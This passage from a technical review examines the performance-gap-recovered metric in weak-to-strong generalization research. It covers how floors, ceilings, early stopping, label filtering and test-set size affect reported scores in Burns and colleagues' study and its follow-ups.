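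Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination that Burns and colleagues tried, even though the training rewards a student for copying its supervisor, mistakes included. On the language tasks, the PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

In chess, PGR fell as the student grew. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy was roughly flat across sizes while the ceiling kept rising. If a supervisor solves 30% of puzzles and its student solves 40%, PGR is 0.4 with a ceiling of 55% and 0.2 with a ceiling of 80%. PGR can therefore fall even when larger students play no worse, because they have more ability that the weak labels fail to bring out.

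Burns and colleagues improved their chess results by using models of intermediate sizes. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. This raised the PGR most for the largest students, whose accuracy now kept improving with size. In early tests, the same method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

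The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with eight billion. The PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets where the score was informative. On four others, all three models were almost perfect, so the gap that PGR divides by was close to zero. EleutherAI measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Because this scale differs from accuracy, only the sign of these scores can be compared with the original results, not their size.

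Reward modeling is the setting closest to how companies train chatbots, and it had the worst scores. Later methods have done better on other preference data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), students trained with ANCHOR scored on average 0.11 points above the ceiling model when the test data came from the same source as the training data, but about 5 points below it on data from other sources.

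### The confidence loss and the GPT-2 headline

The best-known number from the paper is a PGR of nearly 80%, which comes from a change to the training objective. In ordinary training, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) measures only how far the student is from the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the supervisor disagrees:

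L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's predicted probability of a yes, w is the supervisor's label, and f̂ is the student's own prediction converted to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits its target. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

In effect, the formula trains the student towards a blend of the two answers. Suppose the supervisor gives a yes a probability of 0.4, the student leans towards yes, and α is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, which turns the supervisor's hesitant no into a fairly confident yes. The approach works if the student's initial answers are mostly right, but it could equally well reinforce a wrong one.

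The method also uses a small piece of outside information, that the datasets are balanced. The researchers set the cut-off between 0 and 1 so that exactly half of the examples in each batch count as a yes. This made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and it didn't help on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. EleutherAI found that it beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI's models were in a size range where the original results also show little effect, so this result isn't evidence against the large gain with the largest student.

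Burns and colleagues announced that a GPT-2-level model could "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities", with performance close to that of GPT-3.5. Later in the same announcement, they put the result "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5" and referred to "much", rather than "most", of GPT-4's capabilities. In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, they limited the comparison with GPT-3.5 to language tasks.

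A PGR of 80% is a much narrower claim than the headline. It is the median share of an accuracy gap recovered across 22 sets of yes-or-no questions. If a student that recovers 80% of the gap performs about as well as GPT-3.5, then the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on these tasks lies in the last fifth of the gap. The tasks are evidently too easy to separate the two models by much, and recovering 80% of the gap does not mean recovering 80% of what GPT-4 can do. The researchers also did not test whether a weak supervisor could get GPT-4 to write good code or follow instructions.

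The size of the improvement is also unclear. In the paper's introduction, ordinary training of GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovers "about half" of the gap, and the confidence loss raises this to nearly 80%. In the results section, the confidence loss raises it to nearly 80% from about 25%. The two passages may refer to supervisors of different sizes. Either way, a reader who knows only the introduction would think ordinary training recovered twice as much of the gap as it did with the smallest supervisor.

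### The more accurate student with the lower score

A small image experiment provides all the numbers needed to see how the ceiling affects the PGR. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The students were linear probes on two newer vision models that had learned from unlabelled images by a method called DINO. Burns and colleagues tested them on another 10,000 photographs.

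*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO, had already reported linear-probe results for both models. The last two columns show those results and the PGR with them as ceilings.

| Student | Floor (%) | Result (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR (%) | Published result (%) | PGR with that ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
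| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 | 75.3 | 21.9 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 | 32.3 |

ViT-B/8 is the better classifier, and it gained more over AlexNet, 7.6 points against 4.1 for ResNet-50. Its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher. ViT-B/8 is therefore the better choice for accurate labels, even though AlexNet's labels brought out more of ResNet-50's ability, which is what PGR measures. Sampling error could account for some of the difference in PGR. With 10,000 test images and independent errors, the standard errors of the two scores are about 8 and 3 points, so the 16-point gap is a little under two standard errors of the difference. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since all the models were tested on the same images.

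Using the published ceilings reverses the ranking. Burns and colleagues trained their ceiling on 40,000 images, or 40 per category, while the published probes were trained on the full labelled training set, which is about thirty times as large. AlexNet, the supervisor, was also trained on the full set, so it had far more correct labels to learn from than Burns and colleagues' ceiling did. Caron and colleagues also note that such results vary greatly with the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

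I wouldn't call the scores in the last column the true ones, because they combine students from one experiment with ceilings from another, and a student that had AlexNet's labels for a million images might do better too. But the published figures do show that accuracy higher than 63.7% is possible with the ResNet-50 model. Even a method with no training step, which gives a new image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the training set, reached 67.5% with the same model.

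### When the ceiling moves with the method

In reward modeling, Burns and colleagues tried a method that improves both the student and the ceiling. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the dataset, leaving out which reply people had preferred. They wanted to make the subject more prominent in the model's internal workings without training it on any answers.

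The student improved, but so did a model that was given the same extra training and then fine-tuned on correct labels. The researchers therefore raised the ceiling to this model's accuracy. In an invented example, the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 61% and the ceiling is 70%, so the PGR is 10%. The extra training raises the student to 63% and the ceiling to 72%. The PGR is now 30% against the old ceiling but 25% against the new one, because part of the apparent progress was a general improvement unrelated to weak supervision.

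Even with the adjusted ceiling, the PGR rose by about 10 to 20 points. In the main version, only the student and the ceiling model had the extra training, but the PGR also improved when the supervisor had it too. The researchers point out that a leak is still possible because some of the replies came from people or stronger models. Just learning to predict those replies may have shown the student what good replies look like.

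Adjusting the ceiling was right, but it undermines the idea behind the ceiling, because it showed that the same base model with the same preference labels could do better than the first ceiling suggested. There is no reason to suppose that the second ceiling is final.

### Stopping at the best moment

Students often improve early in training and then get worse, because they begin to learn the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly would copy its supervisor and have a PGR of zero. The score therefore depends on when training stops, even within a single pass through the data.

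To see how much this matters, Burns and colleagues used the correct test labels to find the best stopping point. In reward modeling, this typically added about 5 points to the PGR, which is half the ordinary score of 10%. On the language tasks, it added 15 points over training to the end and 10 over stopping by the weak labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the gain over stopping by the weak labels was about 15 points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss, so the confidence loss seems to work partly by preventing the late decline.

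"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls it cheating to use correct labels to choose when to stop training, because a real overseer wouldn't have them. The reported gain is also slightly overstated because it comes from the best of many noisy measurements. The gains from ideal stopping and extra language-model training add up, and together they bring reward modeling to a PGR of 30 to 40%. That figure shows what better methods might reach, but it shouldn't be compared with scores from methods that use only weak labels.

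A milder version of the same problem affects all the results, because the researchers checked their student models against correct labels many times while developing the methods. As a safeguard, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

### What the strong model could do without training

The PGR doesn't include the strong model's performance before fine-tuning, so it can be positive when a student beats its supervisor but is worse than the model it started from. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of chess puzzles, the strong model solves 45% zero-shot, the student solves 35% after training on weak labels, and the ceiling is 70%. The PGR is 15/50 = 30%. With the zero-shot baseline as the floor, it would be −10/25 = −40%, because training on the weak labels lowered the model's performance.

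Something like this happened in the actual chess experiment. The models had seen games by good players during pretraining, so they could solve many puzzles without further training. Burns and colleagues report that some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than a model of the same size that had not been fine-tuned. These comparisons are in an appendix and cannot be seen in the main text's PGR curves.

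OpenAI compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven language datasets. Prompting worked badly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. When the examples carried the weak supervisor's labels instead, the largest students did at least as well as they did with ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better still.

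If a few examples are enough to get good answers from GPT-4, then its knowledge was already easy to elicit, and we should give the supervisor limited credit for the high scores of large students. A PGR of 80% would still be a real result, but it would apply to tasks on which the strong model needed little supervision.

The untrained model sometimes scores below its supervisor. Goel and colleagues' students started 4.1 points below their supervisors, so the usual floor, the supervisor's accuracy, was the stricter one. A zero-shot baseline also depends on the prompt and the model, just as a ceiling depends on training. Wen and colleagues found that base versions of Llama 3 often did no better than guessing on their three tasks, even with a carefully optimized prompt. The most informative report would give the untrained accuracy and its prompt alongside the PGR, so readers can see which floor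 is higher.

Dong and colleagues propose another comparison, the outperforming ratio, which divides the error of a strong model trained on the few correct labels available by the error of the weak-to-strong student. A ratio below 1 means that training the strong model directly on the correct labels works better. In OpenAI's experiments on language tasks, the supervisor had learned from correct labels for half the data, and a strong model trained on that half would probably have come close to the ceiling. This matters to anyone who wants to use the method on today's models to save effort. It doesn't undermine the experiment as an analogy, because the small model stands for a person whose judgement doesn't come from a labelled dataset.

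### Two reasons the scores may be too high

Pretraining leakage is one of two main reasons Burns and colleagues give for why their results may look better than the same methods would with superhuman models. GPT-4's pretraining text contains many examples of people answering questions like those in the tests, so the correct answer was already something the model might say. No text will show a future model how a superhuman system judges a million lines of code, and knowledge that no one expressed in its training text may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting even more than fine-tuning.

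The ImageNet experiment was partly a check for this leakage. The DINO models had seen no category labels in pretraining, and weak supervision still worked, with PGRs of around 50%. Burns and colleagues conclude that leakage doesn't affect that experiment. *Position* (2026), a paper on unsupervised vision models, gives some reason for caution, since it traces how human supervision enters such models through their data and learning objectives. The DINO models had learned from ImageNet itself, where people had chosen the pictures to represent the categories on the test. I think the experiment rules out leaked labels but not the influence of human selection.

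The second reason is that a future model trained on human text will be very good at predicting what a person would say, and could respond to human supervision by giving that prediction. GPT-4 had no comparable practice predicting the mistakes of small language models.

One can measure imitation by how often student and supervisor give the same answer. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only where the supervisor is right, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means the student shares some of its errors. With ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably above that level. The confidence loss lowered it, mainly by reducing agreement on the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This helped the scores in the study, but it makes them hard to extrapolate because the pattern may not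 hold for models that have learned to predict people.

### Equally accurate supervisors with different mistakes

The floor in a PGR depends on how often the supervisor is wrong, but not on which questions it gets wrong. Burns and colleagues tested whether the pattern of errors matters by changing it while keeping the number of errors fixed.

They began with linear probes on a dataset of science questions. In one version, the supervisor was a probe that could see only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, and it barely improved on them. In another version, they made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. The student did far better than these labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn and largely cancel out over many examples. When they added random errors to the labels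 of a fairly good probe, the student recovered only roughly that probe's accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the probe's systematic ones.

They then fine-tuned models on labels with artificial errors, matching the error rate of a real weak model. They placed the errors at random, on the longest or shortest examples, on examples where the ceiling model was least sure, or on those where it was most confidently right. The PGR varied widely with the type of error. Students learned errors on the longest examples especially fast, since length is easy to notice. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

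The last test made imitation as easy as possible. To every question the researchers added a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict and asking what the student thought. A student could now match its training labels perfectly by repeating the verdict. The average PGR was 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The supervisor's labels were exactly as accurate as before. (The uncertainty on the 0.046 is 0.108, because the confidence loss still worked on a few tasks.)

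The predictability of human supervisors' errors presumably falls between that of a small model's mistakes, which were hard for GPT-4 to predict, and that of a verdict printed in the question. The study doesn't show where. The researchers suggested trying people with the knowledge of an eight- or nine-year-old as supervisors for the strongest models, which would at least replace a small model's errors with human ones.

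Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the pattern of errors also matters among ordinary models. Students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after the researchers controlled for those differences. They also compared 130 language models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, supervisors and students from newer models may produce lower PGRs than the pairs in these experiments, even with the same training method.

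## When the ceiling is passed or lies below the floor

PGR works as a share of a gap only if the strong model trained on correct labels outperforms its weak supervisor and no student can outperform that strong model. Both conditions have failed in follow-up studies, where some ceilings fell below the supervisor's accuracy and some students scored above 100%. A score above 100% may reflect a real improvement, a lucky set of test questions or a poorly trained ceiling model, and these can't be told apart from the score alone.

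### Supervisors that beat the ceiling

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* tests a way to discard doubtful labels. The supervisor answers several versions of each question, for example with the answer options in a different order. The student then trains only on the half of the questions where the supervisor's answers vary least. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, the pair whose ceiling lay below the floor on two of four tasks. The last two columns give the values from the PGR formula, including where the paper prints a dash.

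| Task | Supervisor (%) | Ceiling (%) | Ordinary student (%) | Filtered student (%) | PGR, ordinary | PGR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 89.4 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 90.0 | 9.3 | −2.0 |
| ETHICS | 89.4 | 86.5 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 11.6 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 10.5 | −2.4 | −1.1 |
| MMLU | 57.9 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Reporting a dash is clearly better than reporting the scores the formula gives on HellaSwag and ETHICS. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a sentence, the worse student gets 9.3 and the one that beat both supervisor and ceiling gets −2.0. On ETHICS, a set of everyday moral judgements, both students would score above 1 even though they did worse than their supervisor, one of them by 22.5 points.

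The HellaSwag ceiling may not be below the floor. With 5,000 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the gap of −0.3 points could easily be positive on a different set of questions. Even with only 3,000 questions, the ETHICS gap of −2.9 points would be more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has a positive gap, so its PGR is valid but no more trustworthy. The gap is about 13 of 1,319 questions, which is less than one standard error. Another student, whose training gave more weight to reliable labels, reached 12.4% accuracy and a PGR of 0.85. Its accuracy was only 3.2 points higher than that of the student with a PGR of −2.4.

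In theory, a strong model can do worse than its supervisor even with perfect labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for a simplified model without pretraining, adapting a result by Jones-McCormick and colleagues. Each input is a point in d-dimensional space, and its correct label depends only on how far the point lies along one hidden direction, which the model must learn. Without pretraining, the model starts from a random guess at this direction. In 10,000 dimensions, the guess typically has an overlap of about 0.01 with the right direction, where 1 is a perfect match.

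Each training example shifts the guess at the hidden direction, but if the labels have no linear or quadratic trend along that direction, the useful part of the shift is at first much smaller than the noise. When the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, the guess ends up about as far from the hidden direction as it began. The supervisor has a fixed positive overlap with that direction, so it does better than a strong model trained only on correct labels.

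The proof assumes the supervisor's knowledge and doesn't explain how a weaker model would have acquired it. It implies that a ceiling depends on the model's starting point as well as its size, and that pretraining provides a good starting point. Yao and colleagues also trained students from 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B, saved at successive stages of its pretraining. On data about which of two replies is more helpful, students from roughly the first 15 versions didn't beat a supervisor with one billion parameters, but later ones generally did. This fits the theory, although these students were trained on weak labels and the proof is about the ceiling.

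### A PGR of 127% on 500 questions

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports scores above 100% for a method that also filters labels. A small chat model writes ten solutions to each mathematics problem, and the strong model trains only on problems where enough of the ten agree on the answer. This filter discards mostly hard problems, so in a second stage the newly trained strong model answers them, and the researchers add its most consistent answers to the training set. They then train the original strong model again on the larger set.

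With Llama 3 models, the best students reached a PGR of 120.5% on GSM8K and 121.3% on MATH, a harder benchmark. With DeepSeek models, the best PGRs were 90.0% on GSM8K and 126.8% on MATH. The floor and ceiling for the 126.8% result were 11.4% and 19.6%, a gap of only 41 questions on a 500-question test, so each question moves the PGR by 2.4 percentage points.

This PGR has a standard error of about 36 points. Comparisons between students are a little more precise because the students all share the same floor and ceiling. The table treats the gap as exact and gives standard errors for independent results and for results with a correlation of 0.5.

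| Comparison on the 500 questions | Difference in questions | Difference in PGR (points) | Standard error, independent | Standard error, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student and ordinary student | 25 | 61 | 30 | 21 |
| Best student and ceiling | 11 | 27 | 31 | 22 |
| Best two-stage and best one-stage student | 3 | 7 | 32 | 22 |

The gain over ordinary training is two to three standard errors, so the filter probably helps, although picking the best of 20 variants exaggerates the benefit. The lead over the ceiling is about one standard error. The three extra questions from the second stage are no evidence that it helps on this benchmark.

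The researchers recognized that 500 questions might be too few, and tested 13 of the DeepSeek variants on 5,000. The floor was 9.34% and the ceiling 20.12%. Twelve of the 13 scores fell, and the number above 100% dropped from seven to three. A variant that had scored exactly 100% fell to 76%, and the score of 126.8% fell to 107.2%. If the 5,000 questions include the original 500, as the paper's description suggests, we can subtract those and look only at the 4,500 that weren't used to choose the winner. On these, the winner's PGR is about 106%, and it is 28 questions above the ceiling, which is less than one standard error if the errors are independent.

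Scores such as 119.5% fell below 100% on the larger test because the ceiling rose slightly and the students did worse on the new questions. The paper attributes the drop to the weak model's poorer result on that test, but that can't be the main reason. Lowering the floor raises the PGR of a student below the ceiling, and it moves the PGR of a student above the ceiling down towards 100% but never below it. The results do support the more modest claim that filtered labels from a weak chat model trained the strong model about as well as correct solutions did.

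### What besides chance can lift a student above the ceiling

Testing on new questions and repeating the training runs shows whether a score above 1 is luck. If the score stays above 1, three explanations remain: the ceiling model was poorly trained, the supervisor has information the strong model lacks, or the method would also improve the ceiling model. More than one of these can be true.

To check whether the ceiling model was poorly trained, researchers can give it more correct labels, other settings or another answer format, and see whether the student still beats it. The format alone can make a large difference. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, the ceiling on GSM8K was 80.4% when the models wrote out their reasoning and 30.9% when they answered directly, while the supervisor's accuracy dropped from 74.8% to 14.6%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization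 with Reliability-Aware Alignment* asked for the number before the explanation, which may be why the ceiling for Llama3-8B was only 12.6%. With a floor of 11.6%, a student that learned to reason first and reached 74.8% would have a PGR of 6,320%.

That paper also used the same training settings for every model. Llama3-8B's low ceiling on ETHICS could therefore mean the settings suited Mistral-7B better. A search over learning rates for both models would help settle the question.

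Wrong labels can be better than correct ones if the training method is itself biased. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for squared error and methods whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Many such methods pull predictions towards zero to avoid fitting noise. Suppose a method predicts 80% of the labelled value. If the true value is 10, correct labels lead to a prediction of 8. A supervisor that overestimates every value by a fifth gives a label of 12, and its student predicts 9.6. The student beats the ceiling because the supervisor's error cancels part of the method's bias. Researchers could detect this by weakening the pull towards zero and retraining the ceiling model.

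Goel and colleagues proposed their higher ceiling because they think the supervisor has knowledge of its own. To check whether students learned any of it, they sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. Students answered correctly 71.9% of the time when only the ceiling model was right and 42.2% of the time when only the supervisor was.

The average accuracies imply that these groups make up about 10% and 2.9% of the questions. The first therefore contributed roughly 7.2 points to the students' accuracy and the second 1.2 points. Goel and colleagues take the 42.2% as proof that knowledge passed from supervisor to student. But training runs vary, so a second ceiling model would also get some of the first one's mistakes right. The missing control is to train that second model and measure its accuracy on the same 2.9% of questions. If it scores well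 below 42.2%, the supervisor's labels must have added something.

Their measure of how similar two models' mistakes are can help to choose pairs for such a test. It is itself a normalized score, with the agreement expected by chance as the floor and perfect agreement as the ceiling:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version of κ, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 91% instead, κ is 0.5. The paper's version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. A supervisor with a low κ is more likely to be right where the student is wrong, while one that makes the same mistakes as the student can teach it little.

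The supervisors in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* may well have had such knowledge. They were chat models, with additional training after pretraining, while the strong models were base models without that training. The supervisors' solutions could have taught the strong models a better way to work through problems than the reference solutions did.

Researchers can check whether a method would help any model by applying it with correct labels. Burns and colleagues did this in reward modeling, where extra language-model training raised the ceiling as well as the student's performance. The HellaSwag result needs the same check, because the filtered student that beat the ceiling saw several versions of each question, while the ceiling model saw one. When the researchers cut the filtered data to the original size, the student's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.4%,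 below the ceiling.

### Near-lossless recovery

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, report "near-lossless" weak-to-strong training in general knowledge, mathematics and chess. They train a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether the supervisor's answer is correct. The network gives each weak label a trust score, and the student trains on the labels with the highest scores. The network learns from correct labels on other data, such as MMLU for general knowledge, or on separate puzzles from the same collection for chess.

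Their score, which they call recovery, uses the untrained student instead of the supervisor as its floor. The ceiling is the same model trained on an equal number of correct labels. The PGR column below shows the result with the usual floor.

| Task and models | Supervisor (%) | Untrained student (%) | Filtered student (%) | Correct labels (%) | Recovery (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
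| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 96 | 99 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 91 | 97 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 76 | 50 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 110 | 113 |

For general knowledge, the untrained student is the stricter and better floor. Ordinary training on weak labels brought OLMo2-13B to 74.7%, less than a point above its untrained accuracy. Its recovery is 12%, but its PGR, which uses the supervisor as the floor, would be 83%, almost all of which the model had before training. In chess, the supervisor is the stricter and better floor. Every untrained model scored zero, which suggests that none of them gave answers in the required format, so the recovery score includes gains from learning that format. With the supervisor as the floor, OLMo2-13B closes only half of the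 gap.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call a result near-lossless if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the filtered student and the ceiling. The student matched or beat the ceiling by this standard in 13 of 20 pairings of models and tasks. The standard is easier to meet when a task has few test questions, because real differences are harder to detect. The absolute accuracies are more convincing, because the student is within a point of the ceiling in the general-knowledge and mathematics rows above.

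Of the filtered labels, 98% were correct in general knowledge and 95% in chess, so it is less surprising that training on them works almost as well as training on correct labels. In the harder of the two mathematics experiments, only 69% were correct, which makes the high recovery there more impressive.

For chess, they also tested the filter with correct labels, a check that the HellaSwag result lacks. They kept the puzzles the filter had chosen and replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, which changed only 4.7% of the labels. With these labels, Qwen3-14B scored 43.6%, compared with 39.9% on randomly chosen puzzles and 44.1% with the supervisor's moves. Most of its lead over the ceiling therefore came from the choice of puzzles, and its recovery against the new ceiling is 101%.

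The 8B student scored 36.2% when trained on the chosen puzzles with official solutions, 37.0% with random puzzles, and 38.0% with the supervisor's moves. The choice of puzzles therefore doesn't explain why this student did best with the supervisor's moves. Some of the moves counted as wrong may have been better than the official solutions, since the chess program Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move higher.

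The chess ceiling was also far below the best score the model could reach. When each trained student became the supervisor of the next larger model, Qwen3-14B ended at 48.2%, eight points higher than when it was trained on the same number of correct labels. A ceiling model trained on many more of the available puzzles might score higher than 48.2%.

### When the strong model needs no weak labels

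The label-free experiments by Wen and colleagues had no weak supervisor at all. Their search for consistent labels, which they call internal coherence maximization, starts from a few random labels (typically eight) and adds or changes one at a time. For a set of labels D, the search tries to maximize

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is high when the pretrained model can easily predict each label from all the others, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled "true". The weight α balances the two. Early in the search, the method sometimes accepts a change that lowers U to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

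On GSM8K solutions, the model reached 77.0% with its own labels and 78.1% with correct ones. On the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the corresponding figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the better reply, the model scored higher with its own labels (68.0%) than with human labels (65.5%). The published errors of 0.5 to 1.0 points cover variation between three training runs but not the choice of test questions. Because Alpaca has only 933 questions, that choice adds a standard error of about 1.5 points to each figure, so the 2.5-point lead is less certain than the published errors suggest.

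In another task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model reached 79.7% when trained on its own labels and 80.5% when trained on correct ones. With the humans as the floor, the PGR is 96%, although no person had labelled any training examples.

A high PGR therefore doesn't show that the weak labels taught the student anything. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, its student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, while the same strong model reaches 79% on labels it generated itself. The PGR is 75%, but the student scores four points lower with the supervisor's labels than with its own. On tasks like these, PGR mostly measures how readily the strong model recognizes the concept behind the question. The label-free method also came closer to the ceiling with a larger model on TruthfulQA, so a PGR that rises with the student's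 size doesn't necessarily mean that larger students use supervision better.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why the method can keep up with training on correct labels. It treats a preference for coherent answers as a form of regularization, which keeps a model from fitting accidents in its training data. Ordinary training on correct labels lacks this regularization and can overfit, which would lower the ceiling. However, a control experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that the content of the labels matters too. They added random errors to correct labels until the accuracy matched that of the model's own labels. The model's own labels gave substantially better results, so label accuracy alone doesn't determine how good the student will be.

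People still have to specify what they want. Each task came with a description, such as which reply is more helpful, and the method failed when the right answer depended on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. Weak labels are most useful in such cases because they carry information about the goal that the strong model can't infer. PGR on those tasks would be a better measure of supervision than PGR on tasks about common misconceptions.

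Human labels also kept an advantage on precise tasks in a larger test. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with human labels for its reward model and one without. The two had similar average scores, but the version without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

### The outperforming ratio

If the strong model needs few or no weak labels, the supervisor's accuracy is the wrong standard for judging whether weak supervision was worthwhile. Dong and colleagues' outperforming ratio instead compares the student with a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's few correct labels. A value above 1 means the student did better.

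They derive both measures for linear regression with noisy labels. The supervisor learns from n correct but noisy labels and then labels N further examples for the student. Let the strong model need a features to represent the task and the weak model b features, with an overlap of k between them. If both can represent the task almost perfectly, and the noise has variance σ², the expected squared errors are:

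- supervisor: σ² · b / (n − b − 1)
- student: σ² · [k + (a/N)(b − k)] / (n − b − 1)
- strong model trained on the n labels: σ² · a / (n − a − 1)
- ceiling: σ² · a / (n + N)

The student inherits the supervisor's error in the features they share, but averages out most of the remaining error over the N examples. The next table uses a = 100 and b = 200, as in the paper's synthetic experiments, and N = 10,000, with errors in units of σ².

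| n | Overlap k | Supervisor | Student | Direct training | Ceiling | PGR (%) | Outperforming ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 1.005 | 0.060 | 0.334 | 0.010 | 95 | 5.6 |
| 400 | 90 | 1.005 | 0.458 | 0.334 | 0.010 | 55 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.111 | 0.0066 | 0.053 | 0.0083 | 102 | 8.0 |

When the overlap is large, the PGR is a respectable 55%, but training the strong model on the 400 correct labels would have worked better. Their simulations show the same pattern. They also find that direct training eventually overtakes the student as n grows, because real models can't represent the task perfectly and the student inherits some of the supervisor's shortcomings.

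The PGR in the last row exceeds 100% for a reason other than chance or poor tuning. The ceiling model learns from labels that each contain independent noise, while the supervisor has already averaged out much of the noise in its own. The advantage is tiny and would disappear if the supervisor had even a small systematic error. But something similar could happen with human preferences, where one person's label is often a poor guide to the majority view.

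The ratio would be informative for trust functions because the predictor needs correct labels, and someone with labelled chess puzzles could train the strong model on them directly.

### Remedies

Clipping scores to the range from 0 to 100% makes a table look tidier but makes the results less accurate. On HellaSwag, it would give a perfect score to the student that did worst and zero to the one that did best. It also distorts averages. Suppose a method's true PGR is exactly 100%, with a standard error of 36 points as on the 500 MATH questions. Clipping would lower every result above 100% but leave nearly all the results below it unchanged, so the average over many repetitions would be about 86%. With the same standard error, a method that recovers nothing would average about 14%.

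Leaving out tasks with small gaps is more defensible if researchers fix the rule before they see the students' results. For example, they could require a positive gap of at least four standard errors. If the errors are independent, this would rule out HellaSwag, ETHICS and GSM8K for the pair of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. It would also rule out the 500-question MATH set, where the gap is 3.6 standard errors, but not the 5,000-question set, where it is about 15. The drawback is that the average would then leave out cases where the supervisor is nearly as good as the student.

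If the ceiling model was poorly trained, retuning it addresses the cause. The ceiling should get as many attempts as the student, with the same choice of examples and the same amount of data. In the MATH experiment, the researchers reported 20 variants of the student but only one ceiling. However, each improvement to the ceiling lowers the PGR of earlier students, so scores from different papers remain comparable only if researchers agree on a ceiling and publish it. Retuning can't help when the supervisor knows more than the strong model about some questions.

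The safest remedy is to report the accuracies of the supervisor, the untrained strong model, the student and the ceiling, and to add a PGR only where the gap between floor and ceiling is wide. Readers can then choose another floor or catch a mistake. For instance, the main text of *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* gives 18.2% as the accuracy of ordinary weak-to-strong training with Llama 3 on MATH, but its results table gives 27.2%, and only the table's figure fits the reported PGR of 36%.

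Goel and colleagues also ask researchers to release each model's answer to every question. With those answers, anyone could calculate a PGR's error from paired results instead of guessing the correlation, and could check whether a student's extra correct answers came from its supervisor.

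## Ceilings for easy-to-hard and cross-domain generalization

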